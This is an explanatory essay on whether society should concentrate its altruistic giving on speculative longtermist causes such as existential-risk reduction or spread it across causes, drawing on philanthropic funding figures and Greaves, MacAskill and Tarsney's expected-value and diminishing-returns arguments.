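# Should society concentrate its resources on speculative longtermism or spread them across causes?

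## What would it mean for a society to concentrate on speculative longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that a key moral priority of our time is to make the long-term future go better. Its proponents argue that people who will live thousands or millions of years from now matter morally, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that our actions today can affect how well they live, or whether they live at all. The best-known way to act on this view is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly bad and irreversible outcome, such as a permanent tyranny. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

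Both views have found most of their supporters within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, date the movement's beginnings to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists sort the world's problems into cause areas, which are broad problems that money and work can address, such as malaria, factory farming or extinction risk. Disagreements begin when they compare these areas.

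A hypothetical village council has $50,000 to spend on doing good. It can pay for a vaccination drive that will almost certainly save two lives, or it can reinforce the old dam up the valley. An engineer thinks the dam has a 1% chance of collapsing in the next decade, that a collapse would kill all 2,000 villagers, and that reinforcing it would lower the chance to 0.8%. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That is about two lives saved for the vaccination drive and four for the dam (0.2% of 2,000). A council that goes by expected value therefore reinforces the dam, although there is a 99.8% chance that the work will make no difference.

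Suppose the council also counts future villagers, and that a collapse would end the village for good, while otherwise forty more generations of 2,000 people would live there. The lives at stake become 82,000, and the dam's expected value rises to 164. The clinic's score barely changes, because the village's population soon recovers from losing two people. Longtermists apply the same reasoning to humanity, whose future could include far more people than the village's.

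But the engineer's figures are guesses. Here, a cause is speculative when its estimated value rests on uncertain reasoning that nobody can soon check against results. The clinic can count its patients, but nobody can observe a flood that the repairs prevented. If the engineer has overstated the benefit tenfold, the dam is worth 0.4 lives counting only present villagers, and the clinic is the better choice. If future people count too, the dam is still worth about 16 lives, and the engineer would have to be wrong by a factor of more than eighty before the money should go to the clinic.

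Speculative longtermism covers causes where the stakes lie in the far future and the estimates are hard to check. Some causes meet only one of these conditions. Work on shrimp welfare is speculative because nobody is sure what shrimps feel, but it isn't about the far future. Some work against pandemics is longtermist but rests on fairly ordinary evidence.

Real councils meet every year and face more than two problems. A society's or donor's moral portfolio is the way it divides its altruistic resources among cause areas, much as an investor divides money between shares and bonds. A society concentrates on speculative longtermism when it puts nearly all of those resources into projects like the dam.

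### What the disagreement is about

Participants in this debate disagree about whether long-term causes should get nearly all of society's resources, though the definitions in use make this easy to miss. Very few think those causes should get nothing.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) defines longtermism as the view that "the largest portion of our current resources" should go to work to ensure a long and good future for humanity. This is a much greater commitment than the milder definition, "a key moral priority", which a society could satisfy with a tenth of its giving. The difference has annoyed critics. *A harmful idea*, a hostile post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the milder definition "very misleading" and contrasts it with MacAskill's claim that anyone who wants to do the most good should focus on changes that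 improve the very long-run future.

Pettigrew also gives a version of the central argument that shows how it could lead to concentration. In this version, people have a fixed amount of some resource to devote to global priorities. The longtermist's favoured projects have greater expected goodness than any of the alternatives, including projects for the health and well-being of people alive now, so the resource should go to the longtermist's projects. This reasoning doesn't depend on how much those projects have already received, so it applies equally to the next fixed amount, and so on until the budget is empty, unless some further consideration stops it. Most of the dispute is about what that consideration might be and how early it applies.

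The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes the far future seriously and regards its outright neglect as a disaster in expectation. Yet he wrote in 2026, using speculative longtermism as his example, that society should not "go all-in on any one cause area", even when concentration appears to promise more expected value than spreading the money. His main reason is that people cannot trust themselves to do such calculations correctly. The share he would give to unusual speculative causes is "neither zero nor 100%". That is sensible but broad, since a society could meet it by giving either 2% or 80% of its altruistic budget to such causes. It is hard to be more definite about the size of the share.

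The percentage also depends on whether "resources" means everything a society produces or only the part it sets aside for doing good. Pettigrew's wording, a resource available for global priorities, suggests the narrower meaning, which is also the more useful one here. Spending nearly all of the world's income on preventing extinction would defeat itself, because people would still need food. The proposal under serious consideration is to devote nearly all foreign aid, charitable giving and public-spirited work to that goal.

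Longtermists also disagree about what a concentrated portfolio would contain. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, examines the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific very high value, so that the only way to improve it is to make the near-worthless futures less likely. If that assumption fails, a longtermist could also spend money on making a surviving civilisation better. This section uses existential risk as its main example because most of today's spending figures concern survival.

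### A donor, a foundation and a society

The question of whether to concentrate on speculative longtermism has to be answered separately for a donor who gives a few thousand dollars a year, a foundation that gives hundreds of millions, and a society whose portfolio is the sum of what everybody gives. People often confuse these three scales.

Suppose someone believes that society should ideally put a fifth of its giving into reducing existential risk, and sees that it actually puts in far less than a hundredth. If she has $5,000 and wants to move society's giving towards her ideal, she has reason to give all of it to existential risk. She concentrates her own giving because she wants society's to be diversified. If society were already putting more than a fifth into existential risk, someone with the same ideal should give all her money to other causes. A foundation falls somewhere between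 an individual and society. It is small beside a government, but it can be the main source of money in a narrow field, and then its own spending changes how much good the next dollar does.

The same sum of money matters differently to small donors, large donors and society as a whole. In July 2026, GiveWell, which researches the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply and steers donors towards them, announced a near-term commitment of $1 billion from the foundation Coefficient Giving. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises donors who give thousands to carry on as before, because GiveWell's marginal programmes remain among the best things an ordinary donor can fund. It says donors who give millions should probably stop adding to GiveWell's funds and build organisations that can absorb future large donations. For society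 as a whole, $1 billion is about half of one per cent of a year's foreign aid.

### Who pays for what today

World output was about $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Rich countries' foreign aid is small by comparison and has been shrinking. The OECD (2026), which keeps the official count, put the total from its main donor countries at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% the year before. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%. After inflation, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest one-year drop since records began. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%.

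In April the OECD projected that development aid would fall a further 5.8% in 2026. By June it projected a fall of 6.9%, and of 11.6% for sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP's *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%* (2026). *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still cited the 6.9% figure in late November.

Foreign aid, which people would class as spending on global poverty, serves a mixture of motives and purposes. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions, which was more than donor countries gave directly to all the least developed countries combined. The official aid total also includes the cost of housing refugees inside donor countries.

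Private charity is larger than foreign aid. Americans alone gave $617 billion to all charitable causes, at home and abroad, in 2025, according to a figure that *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes from the technology news site TechCrunch. Adding foreign aid brings the total to $791 billion. This is a rough floor for the rich world's altruistic budget because it leaves out private giving outside America.

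The best-documented funder of work on existential risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that instead of hiring their own foundation staff, the couple set up a joint project with GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, the project launched as Open Philanthropy in 2014. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name better suited a funder and adviser working with many donors. More than $200 million of the money it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures.

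In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), the socialist magazine Jacobin used this funder's accounts to argue that effective altruists mostly pay each other. It reported that nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, or about 58%, went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

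The $840 million figure is too low. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the year's total at over $1 billion, more than 50% higher than in 2024. Jacobin's source was the *EA Grants Database*, a website that uses a script to collect grant records that funders have published, so it leaves out grants that have been approved but not yet listed. One early user found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages showed newer ones. The site's creator then fixed the fault. The database may also omit money that Coefficient Giving directs on behalf of other donors.

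Coefficient Giving's own breakdown does not fully explain the gap between Jacobin's total and the official one. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that it approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people in the field, and $65 million for biosecurity. These add up to about $816 million, which is close to Jacobin's total but nearly $200 million short of the official one. Grants for AI policy, which the $351 million does not explicitly cover, may explain some of the difference.

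The long-term share therefore depends on which grants count as long-term. It is at most 42% of the total if only the itemised $416 million counts, and about 60% if everything outside the health, wellbeing and animal grants does. Jacobin's 58% falls within that range and is probably not far off. Its contrast between $490 million and $150 million is more misleading, because the rest of the portfolio also includes farm animals, housing reform and economic growth. On Coefficient Giving's figures, the ratio of long-term to other grants is closer to three to two than three to one.

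A second caution about all these totals is that grant categories are based on what a project is about and give little indication of why someone funded it. Coefficient Giving justifies its urgency on AI partly by the possibility that transformative systems will arrive within the next few years, which would affect people now alive. Someone with no interest in the far future could therefore fund many of the same projects.

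Funding is tilting further toward longtermist causes. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first months of 2026.

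Its giving to global health is growing too, largely through GiveWell. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the organisation made $418 million of grants in 2025 and had committed over $400 million by the middle of 2026. It expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, partly by accepting somewhat less cost-effective programmes than before. About $50 million of the grants made in the first half of 2026 went directly to needs created by the aid cuts. Government aid fell by about $41 billion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, so private philanthropy of this kind can rescue particular programmes but cannot replace government funding.

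| What the money is for | Amount | For every $1 million of world output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charity, all causes, 2025 | $617 billion | about $5,200 | Canelakes |
| Foreign aid, 2025 | $174.3 billion | about $1,500 | OECD |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes, 2025 | over $1 billion | over $8 | Coefficient Giving |
| GiveWell's grants, 2025 | $418 million | $3.50 | GiveWell |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and biosecurity, 2025 | $416 million | $3.50 | Coefficient Giving |
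| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and biosecurity, 2026 | over $1.15 billion | over $9 | Coefficient Giving |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Coefficient Giving provides some of the money GiveWell grants, for instance, and Coefficient Giving's total includes the AI and biosecurity money.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists other funders worried about extinction besides Coefficient Giving, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances and which gives mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. The world total is hard to estimate because it depends on whether one counts government pandemic programmes, arms control, or the safety staff of AI companies. But even a large error would not change the conclusion. If everyone else together spent nine times as much as Coefficient Giving will in 2026, the total would be about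 $11.5 billion, or roughly one dollar in every 11,000 that the world produces. That would equal about 1.5% of the $791 billion of American charity and foreign aid.

This is how one funder can lean heavily towards long-term causes while the society around it spends almost nothing on them. Someone who learns that Coefficient Giving puts half or more of its money there, and concludes that the world spends too much on the far future, has confused one funder's budget with society's. It would also be a mistake to conclude from society's low spending that it should concentrate on these causes. Low spending is a reason to think the next dollar might do a lot of good, but it doesn't show whether the right share is 3% or 90%. Reaching 90% of the $791 billion would take about 600 times what Coefficient Giving is spending on AI and biosecurity this year.

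### Money that has not arrived yet

These proportions could change soon, because some of the people who worry most about AI have become very rich from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes three streams of promised giving. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic matches at up to three to one. Including the matching shares, these two streams were worth about $136 billion at the listing price.

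The third stream comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have all promised to give away 80% of their personal stakes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values these pledges at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued them at $79 billion, using the latest private valuation. Anthropic's share filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with timing and recipients undecided. The pledged wealth is all in stock, so its value changes with the market. Little of it can be donated before the spring of 2027, because most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until then, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing.

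It is not yet clear whether the money will go to far-future causes. Sataua notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presented the founders' pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI may bring. The Public Benefit Fund may support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, including workers affected by AI. One of the company's first gifts since the listing plans became public was $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, with early grants to a food bank and a winter shelter. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many technology donors, told Pollard that he saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

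Pollard also reports a back-of-envelope estimate, made in May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If all of it went to reducing existential risk, it would be about thirty times what Coefficient Giving now spends on AI and biosecurity, but less than 5% of American charitable giving and rich governments' aid combined.

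## Why might concentrating on the far future do the most expected good?

Anyone who wants most of a society's giving to go to the far future needs to show that the money would do more good there than anywhere else. The usual argument applies the village council's reasoning about its dam on a larger scale. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) sets it out in five steps, roughly as follows.

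1. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI have raised the risk of an existential catastrophe to a worrying level.
2. Society could reduce that risk significantly, for instance through pandemic preparedness, AI safety tools and efforts to avoid war between great powers.
3. The whole future of humanity is at stake, and it could last for millions or billions of years. Even a tiny cut in the risk therefore has enormous expected value.
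4. Nearly all of that value lies more than a century away.
5. So the expected benefits of cutting the risk are far greater than those of anything that pays off within the next hundred years.

Greaves and Tarsney assume these steps to see how much follows from them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend and quantify the steps in *The case for strong longtermism*, now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

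The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier case for this idea in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), arguing that every year's delay in settling space forgoes a huge number of good lives. He concluded that total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, should care more about the chance that humanity ever settles space than about how soon it does. Greaves and MacAskill try to defend a similar priority without relying on space settlement or total utilitarianism.

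### How many people the future might hold

If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as the average hominin species, and ten billion people live each century, there would be 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach the same number by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and counting no future lives if it doesn't.

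Settling space could make the number of future lives far larger. Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimates 10²⁷ future lives in a settled Solar System and 10³⁶ in a settled Milky Way. If conscious digital beings are possible, the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵. Because the argument uses the expected number of lives, the largest scenarios dominate the total even for someone who thinks they are very unlikely. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

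Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They also run their calculations on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes any chance of space settlement or digital minds.

Greaves has used much smaller numbers elsewhere. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, she offered 10¹⁵ as a plausible average across all the possibilities, including space. That is a billionth of the minimum she and MacAskill call reasonable. With Tarsney, she gives 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate.

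Greaves and Tarsney add that only about 100 million of those lives fall within the next hundred years. This is almost certainly a mistake. Eight billion people are already alive, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley expect more than ten billion births this century. A hundred million is closer to the number of births in a single year. If the figure is ten billion, the next century contains about a millionth of the expected total instead of a hundred-millionth, so the fourth step still easily holds.

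### Why a cut in risk would last

The argument for concentrating on the far future works only if spending today can predictably change it. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this makes the far future irrelevant to many decisions. They make an exception for actions that could affect whether the world enters a "persistent state", meaning one it would tend to stay in. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole.

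Extinction would almost certainly be permanent, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Another lasting outcome might be a world under the permanent control of a superintelligent AI, or of a dictator who used one to entrench his rule. Lowering the chance of such outcomes affects everything that would have come afterwards. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve, and removing a near-term extinction risk is worth a share of that entire area.

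### Pandemic spending against malaria nets

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their near-term benchmark, the good done per dollar by the best proven ways of helping people now. GiveWell's 2020 figures put the cost of saving a life with nets at about $4,000, or 0.00025 lives saved per dollar. Greaves and MacAskill assume that this cost stays the same however much a society spends, which favors nets.

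Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example draws on work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method that gave the highest risk and take the geometric mean of the other two, a kind of average suited to numbers of very different sizes, which gives 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would reduce the risk by at least 1%. Applied to a risk of 1 in 22,000, that would lower the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 2.2 million.

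On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, that cut in extinction risk is worth about 45 million lives, or one life for every $5,500. Bed nets save a life for slightly less. On the low estimate of 10¹⁸, the cut is worth about 450 billion lives, or 1.8 lives per dollar, so pandemic spending saves more than 7,000 times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. On the main estimate of 10²⁴, the cut is worth 1.8 million lives per dollar.

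The two options do equal expected good if there will be about 140 trillion future lives. At 10¹⁵ lives, the figure Greaves gave in her interview, pandemic spending does about seven times as much good. That would still be a good reason to move money, but errors in the other inputs could erase a sevenfold lead much more easily than one of several thousandfold.

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and AI. Their results, in expected lives saved for each $100, are as follows.

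| Spending | Cost | Cut in catastrophic risk | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $4,000 a life | not counted | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

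Only AI safety spending beats bed nets in every column, but it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI risk. They note that experts tend to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1–10%, and they use 0.1% to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

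Even the asteroid figures, the most scientific of the set, vary a great deal. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite a 2007 estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to $400 a life, a tenth of the cost with nets. The table assumes the same population but puts asteroid work at more than $3 million a life. Part of the difference reflects progress, because astronomers have now found nearly all the largest asteroids, and the rest comes from different assumptions.

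The nets might also do more good than the table shows, because Greaves and MacAskill leave out the long-run effects of saving lives now. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people today were also the best way to help the far future. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that it is not under standard population models.

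Someone who distrusts every project in the table could instead pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill argue that doubts about whether anyone can affect the far future defeat their argument only if it is nearly certain that nobody will ever find a way. This is a fair reason to spend some money on research, but a weaker reason to send most of a society's giving to the far future now.

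### The premises that do the work

The calculation treats a life in the year 5000 as worth the same as a life today. Economists who disagree apply a rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of a benefit simply because it comes later. Even a small rate defeats the argument for concentrating on the far future. At 1% a year, if ten billion people were born every century forever, together they would count for about as much as ten billion people today. Pandemic spending would then cost about $55 million per life.

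Greaves and MacAskill admit that the argument would not survive a modest positive rate of pure time preference, and defend a zero rate on the grounds that moral philosophers almost unanimously support it. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit among defenders of impartiality about time. Economists are less united, with only 38% of the specialists in one survey agreeing with a zero rate.

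The better defence is an example from Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley. If you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, with no other consequences, you should surely save the two. They accept that people should discount money, because later generations will probably be richer and need it less, but pain doesn't hurt less for happening later. Someone might still care more about their contemporaries, but a fixed preference weakens the case for the far future much less than a compounding discount rate does. If future people counted for a hundredth as much as present ones, pandemic spending would still do about seventy times as much good as spending on bed nets, on the low estimate.

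The argument also counts the absence of future people as a loss. On a person-affecting view, morality is about making people's lives go well and gives no reason to create people, however happy they would be. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the trillions who never existed would have lost nothing. Others think that future lives will be bad on balance, so preventing extinction may do harm.

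Greaves and MacAskill answer both groups using the example of AI. If a badly designed superintelligence or a permanent dictatorship took over, there could still be an enormous population, and its quality of life would be at stake. That can matter on most person-affecting views. A few of these views hold that futures containing different people cannot be compared, but Greaves and MacAskill reject those as implausible.

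Accepting this reply means giving up the pandemic and asteroid calculations, at least where they count lost future generations. The conclusion then depends only on the AI estimate, the least certain in the table. The reply also depends partly on AI systems having lives that can go well or badly, because after a takeover the future population might consist almost entirely of them.

The final premise is that expected value is the right guide to action. A cautious person may dislike gambling on a small chance of success, but Greaves and MacAskill reply that reducing the risk of catastrophe is the cautious choice. They think one of the most plausible ways the argument could fail is by depending on tiny probabilities, but they also think a whole society can change the probabilities enough to avoid this problem.

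### Best and obligatory

Even if all these premises are true and reducing existential risk would do the most good, it doesn't immediately follow that anyone has to do it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore separate two versions of strong longtermism. On the axiological version, how good an option is depends mainly on its effects on the far future. The deontic version is about what people ought to do.

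Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use an example to show the difference between what is best and what is required. A child's football has landed in a pond, and fetching it would please her more than wet clothes would annoy you. Fetching the ball would be best, but you may refuse. If the child herself is drowning, you must go in. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives three conditions for such a duty: some options have much better effects than all the others, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. Greaves and MacAskill think that choices about where to give money meet all three. The second condition is easy to accept for a donor with a fixed sum, since she gives the same amount whichever charity she picks. For a society deciding how much to give in total, the size of the sacrifice is an open question, and they say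 only that no society is near the limit of what morality could demand.

This is known as the stakes-sensitivity argument. Mogensen's *Staking our future* (2019) examines it alongside the puzzle that our choices change which people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill respond to that puzzle by arguing that climate policy also changes who will exist, yet governments plainly ought to act on climate change.

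Another objection is that each future person gains only a tiny chance of a benefit, and that many such chances can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, although one voter or soldier makes almost no difference to any particular person. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A society that closed its malaria programmes to fund AI safety would come close to doing this. So one can accept their view of what would be best and still think a society may, or even must, keep some of its money for people it can save now.

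### From the next dollar to the whole budget

Suppose a society has $100 billion to give away, and that bed nets save 0.00025 lives per dollar and pandemic spending saves 1.8 expected lives per dollar, however much the society spends on each. An even split would save 12.5 million lives through nets and 90 billion expected lives through pandemic work. Moving the nets money to pandemic work would save another 90 billion expected lives but lose the 12.5 million. Every dollar moved increases the expected number of lives saved, so the society does the most expected good by spending all $100 billion on pandemic work.

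If the good each cause does per dollar stays constant as its funding grows, the best cause should get the whole budget, whether it is 1% better than its rivals or 7,000 times better. The society would not spread its money among long-term causes either. On the low estimate, AI work is about 5,000 times as good as pandemic work, so AI work would get all the money.

Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that returns stay constant as spending grows. Their AI estimate is for the next $1 billion, and they made it when Coefficient Giving, then under another name, was spending less than $30 million a year on the problem. Coefficient Giving expects to spend more than thirty times as much this year, so a single funder may already have used up much of the opportunity they estimated. In another footnote, they say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already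 went to the most valuable long-term work. That would be about ten thousand times what Coefficient Giving is spending on AI and biosecurity this year. Greaves and Tarsney likewise hold that the standard argument supports only a "minimal" longtermism about spending near today's levels. Society should put everything into one cause if its returns stay this high as spending grows, but the standard argument gives no reason to think they would.

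## How much would a society spend before returns fell too far?

Suppose the case for the far future is correct at today's level of spending, so that the next dollar spent on reducing existential risk does far more good than the next dollar spent on anything else. As society spent more on risk, the best researchers would already have jobs and the most promising projects would already have grants, so each additional dollar would do a little less good than the one before. Because of these diminishing returns, the marginal value of risk work, meaning the good done by the next dollar, would at some point drop to the level of the alternatives. Society should stop shifting money there, so the right share depends on how much it can spend before reaching that point.

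### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney name two very different answers. A minimal longtermist holds that, for the sake of the far future, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards risks from technologies such as AI and biotechnology. This might still amount to less than 2% of world output, beyond which the best remaining long-term projects might do no more good than helping people now. An expansive longtermist thinks the far future would still be a better use of money even if society already devoted more than half of world output to it, and that this will stay true for at least several decades.

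The standard argument supports only the minimal view, so expansive longtermism needs further arguments. Greaves and Tarsney think that expansive longtermism may be true but that the arguments for it are much more speculative.

How fast returns fall depends partly on how many good uses there are for the money. Greaves and Tarsney look for some beyond direct work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. They like the idea of improving society's ability to forecast dangers, which few people fund. They also find it very plausible that it would help to have a little more "patient philanthropy", in which donors invest money for altruists in later centuries to spend. Speeding up the settlement of space is another candidate. They are unconvinced by faster economic growth, since it may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. They are also very uncertain about campaigns to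 improve moral values, because huge numbers of people have been pushing those values in different directions for thousands of years. These options extend the list beyond AI safety and pandemic preparedness, but it is far from obvious that the longer list could absorb half the world's income.

The minimal view is modest compared with the whole economy, but two per cent of world output is about $2.4 trillion a year, roughly three times the $791 billion of American charity and foreign aid. A society could therefore be minimally longtermist in Greaves and Tarsney's sense and still spend its entire altruistic budget on the far future.

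### Why each doubling might do about the same good

Finding the stopping point requires a curve that relates spending to results. Greaves and Tarsney use one that Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2014, while at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He designed it for one-off problems whose cost nobody knows how to estimate, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a safe superintelligence. A problem meets his test for this kind of uncertainty if no tenfold range of costs, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true cost.

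Take a problem that might cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion to solve. That range covers about twenty doublings. Someone with no idea where in the range the answer lies should treat the doublings as equally likely to contain it, which gives each about a 5% chance. Going from $1 million to $2 million therefore buys the same 5% as going from $500 billion to $1 trillion. These are logarithmic returns. In symbols, if the cost lies between x and y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

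ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and the chance that one more dollar succeeds is 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). What matters for everything below is the z in the denominator: twice the spending means half the marginal value.

Those are the odds for someone planning from the start. If people can tell that they haven't yet succeeded, all the probability now lies in the remaining range, so returns fall more slowly and begin to rise once spending passes about 37% of the maximum, or $370 billion in the example. This effect is weaker for a problem like AI safety, where researchers might wrongly believe they had succeeded.

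Cotton-Barratt derives a similar curve for whole fields of many separate problems. If the difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, then each doubling of the field's budget produces a similar amount of value. This is only a rough fit: in one of his toy fields, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last and all worked on at once, raising total investment from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4, where a logarithmic curve would halve it. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9.

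The philosopher Nicholas Rescher noticed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals have followed the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for that. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, where four times the resources give twice the output. Research on existential risk is a young field, so its returns may follow the square-root pattern.

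The curve can also be badly wrong when people know something about the problem. When a new virus appears, going from $1 million to $2 million will not noticeably raise the chance of vaccinating the world, because somebody still has to make and deliver billions of doses. Cotton-Barratt calls his principle a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. Greaves and Tarsney use it because nobody has defended a better one, and they describe the case for it as "far from conclusive".

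### The best share, step by step

Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society that can spend only on reducing existential risk and on present consumption, with logarithmic returns to both.

- The society now spends 0.001% of world output on existential risk, or about $1 billion a year.
- The poorest people live on about $500 a year. If the society shared out just 4% of world output equally, everybody would live on that.
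- The next dollar spent on risk does R times as much good as a dollar given to one of the poorest people.

Call a dollar to the poorest one unit of good, and let s be the share of output that goes to risk. Since marginal value falls in proportion to spending, the next dollar on risk is worth R × 0.001% / s. Consumption gets the rest, 1 − s. The best way to divide it is equally, because with logarithmic returns a dollar always does most for whoever has least, and the next dollar of consumption is then worth 4% / (1 − s). The society should keep moving money until the two are equal:

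R × 0.00001 / s = 0.04 / (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = R / (R + 4,000).

The figure of 4,000 is 4% divided by 0.001%. Greaves and Tarsney work out the cases R = 10 and R = 10,000, and the other cases follow from the formula.

| R: good done by the next risk dollar, relative to a dollar for the poorest | Best share of world output for risk | Increase over current spending | Left for each person per year |
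|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 250-fold | $12,470 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 2,400-fold | $12,200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20,000-fold | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 71,000-fold | $3,570 |

In the last row, a risk dollar that began at 10,000 units is worth about 0.14 after a 71,000-fold increase in spending. That matches the value of a dollar to someone living on $3,570, which is 500/3,570, or about 0.14, of its value to someone living on $500.

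So if the curve is right, the choice between minimal and expansive longtermism depends on R. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put this ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and that both views are reasonable given the evidence. R depends mostly on how many people the future might hold, although the economist Charles Jones has a spending model that leaves out future generations.

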